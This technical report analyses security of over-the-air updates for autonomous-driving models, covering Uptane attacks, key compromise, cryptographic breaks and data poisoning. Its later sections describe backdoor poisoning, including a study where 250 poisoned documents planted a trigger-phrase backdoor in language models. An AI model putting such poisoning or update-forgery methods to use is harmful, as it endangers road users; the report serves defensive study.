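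An attacker who controls the network but has no keys might resend the metadata for version 41. Its signatures are valid and its version number has not gone down, so only the expiry date can expose the attack. *Best Practices* suggests that the Director's Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets files expire in about a day. After that, the car discards them and reports a possible freeze attack, but it still can't get the newer version 42 while the attacker keeps blocking the connection.

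Someone who has stolen the Director's online keys can also order the car to install version 37, which has a known blind spot. The Director's metadata pass every signature check, but the Image repository lists version 37 with a release counter of 37, which is lower than the car's 41, so the car rejects it. If the thief changes the counter to 43 in the Director's entry, the car rejects the file because the two entries no longer match. It also rejects an entirely new file, because the Image repository has no entry for it. The thief can still order a harmful combination of current files, since each file is genuine and the Director's metadata specify which ones to install together.

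The standard recommends release counters but does not require them. If a manufacturer leaves them out, the thief can install version 37 as long as the Image repository still lists it.

### What is different about model files

Uptane has no special rules for neural networks. According to Uptane's *Best Practices*, an image can contain code, data or both, so a manufacturer can ship weights alone or with the program that runs them. But some of the standard's options work less well for weights than for code.

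The most obvious difference between a model update and an ordinary software update is size. A car on a limited data plan may struggle to download a large model, and an ECU that keeps the old version until the new one has passed its checks needs enough storage for both. Uptane allows delta updates, which contain only the parts of a file that have changed. A delta is much smaller than the full file when a programmer fixes one bug, but retraining usually changes nearly every weight a little, so a model's delta may be almost as large as the model.

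Deltas also make the car rely more on the online server. The Director generates them on demand from its record of the car's current version, and the Primary checks them against the Director's metadata. The people who signed the full model with offline keys never saw the delta. The ECU should therefore rebuild the full file and compare its hash with the one in the Image repository. Otherwise, someone who stole only the Director's keys might be able to alter the weights through the delta.

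A small patch like Elytra's, which adds a product of two thin matrices to the existing weights, would solve the bandwidth problem but complicate this check. The ECU has to compute the new weights itself, and different chips can round the results differently, which changes the hash. Engineers would have to specify the arithmetic exactly, or let the car check the old weights and the patch separately and accept the combined weights without checking their hash.

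Manufacturers with several generations of hardware on the road may have to compile the same trained model separately for each chip. Each compiled file has its own hash and needs its own Targets entry. The hardware identifier stops a car from installing a file compiled for the wrong chip, even if the Director is compromised. But the hashes don't show that two files came from the same trained model, so the manufacturer has to record that elsewhere. If the car does the final compilation itself, it runs a file that nobody signed.

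A model also needs the right processing steps and calibrations. Bhattacharjee and Shi's single package of weights, processing steps and calibrations would let one hash cover all three. Where the parts sit on different ECUs, Uptane relies on the Director to choose compatible versions, and the standard leaves the method to the manufacturer. If a garage replaces a camera and recalibrates it, and the ECU stores the calibration outside its installed image, the version report will not show the change, so the Director cannot take it into account. A model that depends on the old calibration could then pass every check and misjudge distances.

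Manufacturers may also want to roll back a model, because a retrained model can pass its tests and still drive worse than the old one. To the car, however, a return to the old version looks like an attack. *Best Practices* describes two solutions. A manufacturer could never change the release counter, which is simple but lets anyone who breaks into the Director pick an old version, so the document advises against it. Alternatively, the manufacturer could raise the counter only when older versions must never return. If it later needs one of those versions after all, someone must fetch the offline keys and sign the old file again with a higher counter. This is safer but slower, and the delay could leave a whole fleet driving badly for longer.

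### A search for flaws in Uptane

A protocol with this many steps can contain gaps that careful readers miss. *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) uses two programs to look for them. Tamarin analyses the cryptography to work out which messages an attacker could forge and which they could only record and replay. Kind 2 then searches for a sequence of protocol steps that violates a stated property. It produces the attack step by step, proves that none exists in the model, or runs out of time.

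The team checked eight properties. Six concern the ECUs, which should accept only the latest metadata, never return to an earlier version, and never install an attacker's software or software meant for other hardware. They should also never receive or end up with incompatible files. The other two concern the Director, which should accept only the car's latest manifest and reject reports written by an attacker. The nine threat models start with no attacker, then cover control of the network outside the car, control of the network inside it, theft of more and more keys, and a corrupted supplier.

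Eight properties and nine threat models make 72 combinations. Uptane also has optional features, and the team studied four of them. With each feature switched on or off, the total becomes

8 × 9 × 2⁴ = 1,152

To cover all 16 settings in one analysis, the team used a Kind 2 function that looks for the smallest set of missing features that makes an attack possible. They also shortened the model by merging protocol steps, after proving that this would neither hide an attack nor create a false one.

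The search reached a result in 69 of the 72 cases. In those, the programs rediscovered five known weaknesses and found six new ones. The paper's list suggests that three of the six were new attacks and the other three were known attacks that needed less access than earlier work had assumed. The three cases without a result could still be unsafe. One that matters for cars on the road is whether an attacker on the internal network, with no stolen keys, could roll back an ECU that uses partial verification.

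One of the six is a freeze attack. Earlier work had assumed that it required the Director's keys as well as the Image repository's Timestamp and Snapshot keys, but Lorch and colleagues found that it may need no keys at all. The attacker blocks the messages that give the ECU the time, then replays old metadata. The standard requires the ECU to abandon an update if the metadata or the file fails a check, but does not clearly require it to stop if the time is missing. If the ECU continues with the last time it knew, its clock does not advance, so the old metadata never expire. Version 2.1.0 of *Best Practices* is inconsistent on this point. In one passage, the Primary continues without an updated time, but in another, an ECU whose time check fails goes straight to reporting the error.

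Another flaw lets an attacker make the Director accept an outdated manifest. The Director rejects reports whose nonces it has already received, so an attacker can't send the same manifest twice. But an attacker can intercept a manifest before it arrives and deliver it later. The nonce is still new to the Director, so it accepts the manifest and may then choose a perception model to match software that the car replaced weeks ago. Inside the car, an attacker can similarly hold back one ECU's report and insert it into a later manifest, which the Primary signs without checking the reports in it.

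The body that maintains Uptane confirmed all six findings. According to Lorch and colleagues, version 2.1 of the standard addressed both forms of the manifest attack, but the freeze attack was still an open issue when their paper appeared. Version 2.1.0 recommends that the Director check the time in each ECU's report, which should expose a delayed report. Because the check is only recommended, a manufacturer can omit it and still conform to the standard.

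The analysis focused on Secondaries with partial verification, so the results are worse than they would be for a well-designed driving computer. Full verification defeats attacks that install foreign software using only the Director's keys. It probably does less against the two flaws described here, because a stopped clock can leave any ECU with the wrong time and the manifest attack gives the Director false information. The model was also smaller than a real car, with one Primary, two Secondaries and no delegation to suppliers.

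Uptane's security also depends on how well the standard is implemented. Lorch and colleagues found no complete, freely available version to test. They report that the version in Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source system used by manufacturers such as Toyota and Ford, omitted parts of the metadata checks. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier project in which Kirk and colleagues turned a mathematical model of Uptane into tests and ran them on real hardware. The defences worked against the attacks in the model, but freezing became possible when the software skipped expiry checks.

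### Proving a design against its requirements

Hagen and colleagues' own work, published in November 2025, starts from a list of requirements instead of a search for flaws. It examines UniSUF, an update framework that Kim Strandberg of Volvo Cars and colleagues proposed in 2021 for cars with many ECUs. In UniSUF, a component called the Producer packages suppliers' latest tested software for one particular vehicle. Another component, the Consumer, receives the package and installs the software on the ECUs, following the instructions inside.

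The design has eight goals. The software and the keys must stay secret, and the car must process only authentic, unaltered material. Nobody should be able to return a vehicle to an earlier version or reuse a package on another vehicle. The steps must happen in the right order, and the process must eventually end, whether or not the update succeeds. The design emphasizes secrecy more than Uptane does, where encrypting the files is optional.

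Hagen and colleagues divided UniSUF into smaller protocols and expressed the requirements as properties for ProVerif to check. Like Tamarin, ProVerif tests protocols against an attacker who can intercept, alter and insert messages. It confirmed that the design protects secrecy, authenticity and integrity and resists replayed updates. For the last goal, that the process always ends, they rely on a weaker argument from the design, not a ProVerif proof.

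UniSUF's proofs also assume that every component knows the correct time, that an attacker can delay a message only for a limited period, and that the vehicle leaves the factory with a trusted root certificate. The freeze attack on Uptane works because the attacker can cut an ECU off from the correct time indefinitely. UniSUF's proofs exclude that situation, so they do not show that the design would survive it. A manufacturer would have to guarantee the correct time by other means, such as a protected clock in each ECU that runs a driving model.

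## What happens when the keys, the servers or the cryptography fail?

Because Uptane divides the signing among several roles and two servers, the harm from a break-in depends on which keys the attacker gets. The table below covers the case where the driving computer does the full check and enforces release counters, and the attacker can also send messages to the car.

| What the attacker holds | What the attacker can make the car install | What still protects the car | How the fleet recovers |
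|---|---|---|---|
| The Image repository's server | Nothing, though updates may stop | The Director's keys and the offline Targets keys | Staff restore the files from an offline backup and replace any online keys |
| The Director's server | A harmful mix of current files | The offline Targets keys, which block new and old files | Root replaces the Director's three online keys |
| Both servers | A wider range of mismatched files | The offline Targets keys | Both of the above |
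| Copies of the Director's online keys | A harmful mix of current files, on cars whose connection the attacker controls | The offline Targets keys | Root replaces the keys, and each car must receive the new Root file |
| Both servers and the offline Targets keys | Anything | Root, which can still cancel the stolen keys | Root replaces the keys, staff restore the files, and every car goes to a workshop |
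| Both repositories' Root keys | Anything, for as long as the thief likes | Nothing in the update system | Technicians reinstall the keys by hand |

### From a captured server to a stolen Root key

An intruder on the Director can do harm without sending any updates. When a car needs no updates, the Director signs an empty list for it. The intruder can sign a fresh empty list for every car every day, and the fleet will keep a faulty model without receiving an expired file. Uptane's *Best Practices* recommends letting the Director's software add records to its database but not change or delete them, so that an intruder who controls the software cannot erase history that could help the manufacturer work out what happened.

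The Uptane standard excludes the case of an attacker who controls both servers at once, but such an attacker can do only limited harm if the Targets keys really are offline. According to Kuppusamy and colleagues, the attacker could install foreign software only after also stealing the keys of a supplier that signs its own files, and then only on that supplier's ECUs. The harm could still be serious if that supplier makes the driving model.

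A copied key is harder to deal with than a captured server. Administrators may remove an intruder from a server in an afternoon, but a copied key keeps working until the cars receive a new Root file that lists its replacement. The thief needs another way to reach the cars, such as control of a Wi-Fi network, so the attack will probably affect fewer of them. But it is harder to notice, because nothing on the manufacturer's servers looks wrong. A car also looks for the Image repository's new Root file only when the Director gives it something to install, so Uptane suggests sending a dummy update that raises a version number and changes nothing else.

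Stealing the offline Targets keys alone does not let a thief install anything, because a car installs only files that the Director orders. If the thief also controls both servers, they can send every car a driving model of their choosing. The manufacturer can then use Root to cancel the stolen keys, but an ECU running the attacker's software can falsely report that it has accepted the new ones. Uptane therefore advises calling every vehicle to a dealership rather than relying on a remote repair.

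*Best Practices* gives the same first step for stolen Root keys, which is to use Root to replace them. This works if the thief has too few keys to sign alone or has not yet acted. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whose file reaches each car first, because a car accepts the first valid Root file numbered one higher than its own. The thief's file can replace all the manufacturer's keys with the thief's, and a car that accepts it will from then on reject the manufacturer's updates as forgeries.

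If each workshop visit took half an hour, a million cars would need 500,000 hours of work, and some owners would not bring their cars in. A robotaxi company would have an easier time, because it can order its cars off the road and repair them at its own depots.

### Cars that miss the repair

Suppose a thief copies the Director's online keys in March and the manufacturer replaces them in April, while one car sits in a garage from February to June. On a normal connection, the car recovers by itself. It fetches every Root file it missed, in order, checks each against the keys in the previous file, and stops trusting the stolen keys.

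If the thief controls the garage's Wi-Fi, the car never receives April's Root file. It will keep accepting the thief's signatures until January's file expires, which would be the following January if the manufacturer uses the one-year lifetime that Uptane gives as an example. A shorter lifetime would shorten this period, but the manufacturer would have to bring out the offline keys more often. No lifetime helps if the thief has enough Root keys to forge the next Root file, because any car that still trusts those keys will accept it.

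### What a threshold of signatures adds

Suppose each signing key has a 5% chance of theft in a given period, independently of the others. With a single key, the role fails 5% of the time. If any three of five keys must sign, the thief needs at least three:

P = 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The risk falls to about 0.12%, roughly a fortieth of what it was. The manufacturer can also lose two of the keys and still sign.

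The word "independently" does most of the work in this calculation. If the five administrators keep their keys on one machine, a thief who breaks into it gets all five, and the risk is back at 5%. A subtler case is a small chance *c* that one event exposes every key, such as a break-in at the company that manages all five laptops:

P = c + (1 − c) × 0.0012

With *c* at 1%, the total is about 1.1%, nearly ten times the figure for independent keys. Requiring five keys out of eight would cut the independent part to about 0.0015% but leave the total at 1.0%. At that point the manufacturer would gain more by separating the laptops than by adding keys. *Best Practices* applies the same reasoning to the Director, where Timestamp, Snapshot and Targets need only one key each because an intruder on the server could use every key stored there.

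Some thresholds raise the risk of theft. For suppliers who sign their own files, Uptane suggests a minimum of one key out of two, so that losing a key does not stop releases. A thief then needs only one of the two keys, and the chance of theft rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Uptane recommends a higher threshold where a role could affect more ECUs, which would certainly apply to a supplier of driving models.

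A signing threshold can fail if the signers share equipment. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose wallet required several people to approve each transfer. The signers all reviewed the transfer through the same web interface, which the attackers had altered to display a harmless transaction while the signers approved a different one. The attackers didn't need to steal a key. Administrators who approve a model's hash on a shared screen could be deceived in the same way.

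### Malware with a valid signature

SolarWinds makes network-management software called Orion. In early 2020, intruders in the company's systems installed a program that detected when an Orion build started, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build finished. Developers who looked at the source code therefore saw nothing unusual. SolarWinds signed the compromised build and distributed it as an ordinary update from March 2020. The company estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed it. The security firm FireEye discovered the backdoor that December while investigating a breach of its own systems.

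The signature was genuine, and no signing key had to leave the company. Uptane would not have stopped the attack either, because it leaves securing the build system to other tools.

In 2013, attackers stole a signing certificate from the browser company Opera. The certificate had expired, but Opera warned that a few thousand Windows users might have automatically received malware signed with it over 36 minutes. An expiry date protects a computer only if the computer rejects signatures made with an expired certificate, and 36 minutes leaves little time to react.

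### Attacks on the update systems of cars

Researchers have repeatedly attacked cars through their update mechanisms. Kuppusamy and colleagues point to two early cases. In 2015, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away. A chip between the entertainment system and the car's internal network accepted new firmware (the software built into a device) without checking a signature, so Miller and Valasek could install their own version and send commands to the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and posted USB sticks with the fix to owners. In the other case, Corey Thuen found that an insurance company's plug-in tracking device also accepted unsigned firmware.

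Signature checks can fail even when the signing keys are safe. In 2016, Tencent's Keen Security Lab broke into a Tesla Model S remotely and reprogrammed the gateway ECU, which connects the car's internal networks. Tesla responded by adding signature checks to its firmware. In 2017, the lab exploited a flaw in those checks to install its own gateway software without compromising Tesla's keys. A separate flaw gave it access to the Autopilot computer.

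As of early December 2026, no attacker is publicly known to have sent a malicious driving model to a fleet. The published attacks replaced ordinary software, mostly on researchers' own cars. This is mildly reassuring, since stealing offline keys or corrupting a release is much harder than hacking a car one owns. But a corrupted model might look like a badly trained one. If a car misjudged a cyclist, investigators would have to rule out many ordinary explanations before suspecting the model's weights, which outsiders cannot inspect.

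### Factoring records and cheaper forgeries

All of these defences assume that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. In RSA, a widely used algorithm, the public key contains a large number *N*, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor *N* into those primes can compute the secret key. Longer numbers are harder to factor, so *N* is now usually at least 2,048 bits long.

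The public record for factoring one of the RSA challenge numbers had stood at 829 bits since 2020. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored an 862-bit one. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the work took about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time, worth around $414,000, but the main computation lasted only two weeks because it ran on many processors at once. Cognition's AI coding agent, Devin, helped write and tune the code. In *RSA-896* (2026), Stephen Weis of Anthropic reports factoring an 896-bit number sixteen days after Lu's result, with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

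Lu used a known algorithm, the number field sieve. Its running time grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 80 times as much work as factoring Lu's, and would cost about $30 million at his prices. A 2,048-bit number takes about 90 billion times as much work as Lu's. The estimate is crude because memory and data traffic also grow, but the gap is too large for better programming alone to close. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) also concludes that non-quantum computers can't feasibly factor 2,048-bit keys.

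Some older cars may still contain 1,024-bit keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor such keys and cut the cost of forging signatures with them.

Researchers in San Diego and Nancy had already shown in the autumn that an attacker may not need to factor an RSA key to forge signatures. A signing program normally puts a file's hash into a fixed format, called padding, before applying the RSA calculation. Some devices will also apply the calculation to any number a user sends. An attacker with temporary access to such a device can collect enough answers to forge signatures on any file later, without the key. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the team carried out the attack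 for 1,024-bit keys using the equivalent of 1,380 years on one processor core, while factoring would take at least 500,000 years. For 2,048-bit keys, the attack reduces the work from about 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰, still about 34 million times the work of the 1,024-bit attack.

The attack is impractical against devices that enforce standard padding. It matters for updates because manufacturers often keep signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request and never releases the key. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, some of these modules and some code-signing systems can do the RSA calculation without padding, and the team tested its method on one maker's modules. The attack takes billions of requests, which a well-run signing service should notice. But if a manufacturer finds that an intruder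 had such access to a 1,024-bit key, it has to replace the key, even though the key never left the module.

### What the December announcement leaves open

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their tests of unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography. Each company had made its discovery independently. The problem lies in the underlying mathematics, so fixing a program's code would not remove it. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and have restricted access to the findings. They are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography (algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers) by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. The US standards for these algorithms do not share the weaknesses.

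The announcement doesn't specify the affected algorithms and key lengths, or how much an attack would cost. The advice to switch suggests that the problem is in older public-key methods, which include RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures common in small devices. A car manufacturer can't tell from the announcement whether anyone could forge its updates, so it can only find out which algorithms its cars accept and prepare to replace them.

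Requiring several signatures offers no protection against a broken algorithm if all the keys use it, because an attacker could forge every signature the same way. A manufacturer could mix algorithms in the Root role. For example, it could use three keys with an older algorithm and three with a post-quantum one, and require four signatures. An attacker who broke either algorithm could then forge only three of the four.

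The Flame malware was able to abuse Windows Update because part of Microsoft still issued certificates using MD5, a hash function that researchers had broken years earlier. Flame's makers constructed a certificate with the same MD5 hash as one that Microsoft had signed, so Microsoft's signature was valid for theirs too.

### Changing the algorithm in cars already on the road

To replace a signature algorithm across a fleet, the manufacturer first sends software that can check the new signatures, signed with the old algorithm so that the cars accept it. It then sends a new Root file listing the new keys. Once the cars have both, they can stop accepting the old algorithm. These steps must happen while the old signatures are still trustworthy. If a car misses the change and reconnects after someone has broken the old algorithm, it cannot tell a real update from a forged one, and a technician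 has to update it by hand.

Many ECUs check their own software at start-up against a hardware root of trust, which is a key, or the hash of a key, that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. An over-the-air update can replace Uptane's stored keys but not this one, and often not the program in the chip that uses it. An attacker who could forge signatures for that key and write to the ECU's storage could replace the software that checks updates.

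On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators moving to post-quantum cryptography to give priority to firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, which may be impossible to update after purchase, and to plan for replacing hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* adds that the agency's steps include setting up new roots of trust and re-signing existing software. This guidance covers national security systems and defence suppliers, not carmakers, but cars have the same weakness. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US government agencies must adopt post-quantum signatures in their most important systems by the end of 2031, and that the rest should follow by 2035.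 A car sold in 2026 and driven for fifteen years will still be on the road in 2041, six years after the later date.

The NSA's approved list, which Stern (2026) presented in March, includes replacements. It has LMS or XMSS for signing software and firmware, and ML-DSA-87 for signatures in general. LMS and XMSS rely only on hash functions, which makes them a cautious choice, but each key can make only a limited number of signatures. The signer must also track which parts of the key have been used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge a signature. LMS and XMSS would suit Uptane's Root and Image Targets roles, where people sign rarely, but they are a poor fit for the Director, which signs all day and may run on several machines at once. ML-DSA has no such limit and would fit there better.

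ML-DSA depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on these problems. An independent panel of cryptographers found that, at the sizes in the US standards, the attack would need far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. The panel advised organisations to continue the move and to build systems that can change algorithms quickly. For a car, that means leaving spare memory and processing power in its chips for algorithms that nobody has chosen yet.

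Signature size should not be a problem for the driving computer. An ML-DSA-87 signature takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, but that is less than 0.02% of the size of the 27.6 MB detector in AdaptAV. The larger signatures will be harder to handle on small ECUs with little memory and slow connections. Engineers at the chipmaker NXP showed in 2022 that a vehicle processor can check a post-quantum signature at start-up, but there is no public count of the cars on the road that could check one.

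## Can the data that cars send back corrupt the next model?

Even if the signing keys and algorithms are secure, an attacker can influence a driving model's weights by influencing what the cars record or upload. The manufacturer trains the model on that data, then signs and ships the result, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything.

This kind of attack is called data poisoning. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, write it as a change to the training set *D*:

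D′ = D ∪ Δ, with |Δ| ≤ ε

Δ contains the samples that the attacker adds, alters or mislabels, and ε is the maximum size of Δ that the attacker can manage. The attacker wants the trained model to fail, but must keep D′ similar enough to D to pass the manufacturer's data checks. Making a model worse at everything usually takes a large Δ, but making it fail on a few chosen inputs takes far fewer samples, which is why most of the research concerns backdoors.

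An attacker needs to alter only their own data. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes the ability to feed such data into a collection or retraining pipeline as the minimum capability for a backdoor attack. A fleet that learns from customers' cars gives many strangers that capability. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) makes a similar point about traffic data from phones and vehicles, where any malicious or hacked contributor can send false records.

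### False uploads, staged scenes and altered labels

One way to corrupt the next model is to alter recordings before they leave the car, which the car's owner or someone who has broken into it can do. Higgins, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car's serial ports have little protection of their own, and that an attacker who replaces a sensor's feed there can give the system almost any input. A signature on the upload would identify the car that sent it, but would not show that the recorded scene took place. The server can reject recordings that break physical rules, such as a car that jumps sideways between frames, but a careful forger will avoid such mistakes.

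An attacker can stage a scene by arranging objects or traffic where fleet cars will record them. The cars haven't been tampered with and the recordings are genuine. Comparing camera data with lidar, or with recordings from other cars that passed, won't expose the trick because all of them captured the same scene. But the attacker has to be there in person, perhaps many times, and usually can't choose the labels. The exception is imitation learning when the driver's actions serve as labels, because an attacker driving a fleet car then supplies both the images and the labels.

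Tampering with stored data requires access to the manufacturer's or a contractor's systems, but it can affect recordings from every car. An annotator can change labels without touching an image. An intruder can also alter images just before training, leaving the stored copies clean. Training programs routinely crop, rotate or recolour images during training, which is called augmentation. Saving the results would take a new copy of the dataset for every epoch (one pass through the data), so, as *Threat Modeling for AI* notes, there is usually nothing to inspect afterwards. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) describes another way to exploit augmentation, in which the attacker plants altered lidar-style data so that augmentation will generate more of it.

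### How much video would an attacker need?

AdaptAV, the research prototype from North Carolina, retrains its detector on windows of about 9,000 images, or half an hour of driving at the dataset's five frames a second. One per cent of a window is 90 frames, or 18 seconds of video.

In AdaptAV, one car supplies all the data, so anyone who controls that car controls the entire window. The retrained model goes back to the same car, which limits the damage. Zhu and colleagues leave pooling video from several vehicles to future work, but a commercial fleet does pool its data. If 1,000 cars each contribute one window, the training set has nine million frames, and the attacker's 90 frames fall from 1% of the data to 0.001%. To get back to 1%, the attacker would need 90,000 frames, which is five hours of video or everything that ten of the cars upload. However, the poisoned model would then reach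 all 1,000 cars.

Ninety consecutive frames also look much alike, and so probably teach a model less than 90 separate scenes would.

### Experiments with poisoned models

Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *CIS-BA*, poisoned an object detector by changing only the labels in its training data. They found photographs in which a person held an umbrella overhead, then either relabelled the person as a stop sign or deleted the person's label. The trained detector made the same mistakes in nine new videos, filmed in different light and from different angles and distances.

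*BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) describes an attack on a world model, which predicts the next few frames of a driving video. A second network uses that prediction to plan the car's path. The researchers inserted an oncoming delivery rider in a yellow helmet into four frames and left the next four unchanged, so the rider seemed to vanish. Although they trained the planning network only on clean data, it still planned a path straight ahead when the rider appeared, because the world model predicted an empty road.

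*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) describes an attack on models that learn by imitating a demonstrator. The attacker adds a small red patch to some of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerates. Every label remains correct, but the model learns to accelerate when the patch appears.

The table converts the poisoned share in each experiment into an equivalent amount of video in one AdaptAV window.

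| Experiment | Poisoned share | Equivalent in one window | Result when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1.5% | 135 frames, 27 seconds | Over 97% success on real videos |
| *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* | 2.31% | 208 frames, 42 seconds | About 100% control |
| Shuai and colleagues, weaker attack | 2.5% | 225 frames, 45 seconds | Rider vanished and path stayed unsafe in 70.0% of tests |
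| Shuai and colleagues, stronger attack | 5% | 450 frames, 90 seconds | The same in 86.2% of tests |

These shares are small enough to worry about, but attacking a fleet would be harder than running these experiments. Zhao and colleagues trained on everyday photographs, and their attack stopped working when the poisoned share fell below 0.9%. Shuai and colleagues tested planned paths without letting a car or simulator follow them, and even the unpoisoned system failed 12.5% of the time. They also edited their clips by computer to make a rider vanish between two frames. This can't be done on a real road, so their attack would require a compromised car or access to stored data.

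Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned world models produced slightly better images than the clean one and the paths planned from them were slightly more accurate. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar result for a driving model that handles both images and text. With a backdoor triggered by graffiti and a change of language, that model outscored the clean version on most measures. However, objects similar to the intended trigger sometimes set off the world model's backdoor. A rider in blue did so 25% of the time and a yellow bicycle 31%, so testers might find the backdoor by accident.

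More complicated triggers seem to need more poisoned data. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used the movements of other vehicles as the trigger and tested attacks with 10% to 40% of the data poisoned. Patterns involving more vehicles needed more poisoned data. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) needed only 1% for models that control robots, but its attacker first tunes the trigger's texture, size and position against the model. That requires a copy of the model, which someone who buys a car may be able to extract.

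### A share of the data or a fixed number of examples

Pooling protects a fleet only if the attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the phrase.

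A hundred documents were not enough to poison the models, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models, even when it increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

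If driving models behave the same way, pooling data from more cars will give the attacker more cars to send poisoned data from, without diluting its effect. The weaker attack by Shuai and colleagues used 744 frames with the rider inserted, about two and a half minutes of video at AdaptAV's frame rate.

The number itself may not carry over to driving models. A trigger phrase is identical every time, while a yellow helmet appears on camera at many sizes and in all kinds of light, so a driving model may need more examples to learn it. Gibberish is also simple to teach, and Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may take more data. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. The driving experiments don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned clips matters, because they varied the share in a dataset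 of roughly fixed size, so both rose together. To separate the two, someone would have to keep the number of poisoned clips fixed and add more and more clean driving. Until then, a manufacturer shouldn't count on the size of its fleet for protection.

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in the language models, though slowly and unevenly. This could help a system like AdaptAV, which moves on to new recordings with every window. It would help much less if the manufacturer kept the poisoned clips in a permanent collection, because the model would relearn the backdoor at each retraining.

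### Why choosing rare scenes can help the attacker

In practice, a manufacturer looks for unusual scenes to train on, whereas the dilution calculations assume a random sample of what its cars record. The scoring formula from Xu and colleagues gives higher scores to scenes that are dangerous, unfamiliar or confusing to the current model, and an attacker can design a scene to be all three.

Suppose the manufacturer keeps only the most unusual 1% of the nine million pooled frames, or 90,000. If all 90 of the attacker's frames are among them, the attacker's share rises from 0.001% to 0.1%. With 900 such frames, or three minutes of video, the share is back at 1%. Zhu and colleagues got their best results by keeping frames in which objects appear or disappear, which an attacker can easily stage.

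Experiments on active learning, in which a model chooses the examples it will learn from next, show how strong this effect can be. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (2021), the learner could choose 500 images from a collection in which clean images outnumbered poisoned ones by eight to one. It chose all 500 poisoned images, while random choice would have picked about 63. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) poisoned 0.5% of a standard dataset of small images. The paper's measure of how often the learner selected poisoned images rose to about 81% when the learner preferred images it was unsure about, and stayed between 1% and 12% when it chose at random. Both experiments used ordinary image classifiers, and the poison in the first was designed to attract the learner, so a driving fleet might be less vulnerable.

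A manufacturer could limit how many clips it accepts from any one car or any one place. A limit per place would help against staged scenes, which many uncompromised cars may record at the same junction. A limit per car is harder to enforce if, as in Tesla's Fleet Learning programme, the clips are not linked to a vehicle. The manufacturer would have to count each car's clips before removing the link.

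### What automatic labelling stops and what it lets through

AdaptAV's cars upload video without labels, and a large cloud model, the oracle, labels it. A car therefore cannot make the label changes in *CIS-BA*. The oracle's labels can even turn an attack into useful training data. If someone puts up a sticker that fools the small model in the car but not the oracle, video of the sticker enters the training set with the correct label, and the next model learns to ignore the sticker.

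The oracle protects the next model only when it labels scenes correctly. Its average precision on signs was 48%, far above the small model's 9% but still low, so an attacker may not have to search long for scenes that it gets wrong. Someone who poisons the oracle's own training data can make it mislabel even video from uncompromised cars.

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) shows that an attacker can exploit automatic labelling without supplying any labels. Semi-supervised learning starts with a small labelled set, guesses labels for a much larger unlabelled one, and trains on the guesses. The attack needed control of only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, while comparable attacks on human-labelled data needed 1%. The model labelled its own training data, so one mistake could lead to others. AdaptAV's oracle stays fixed while the small model learns, which should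 prevent this, but the risk would return if a company regularly retrained its labelling model on labels that model had produced.

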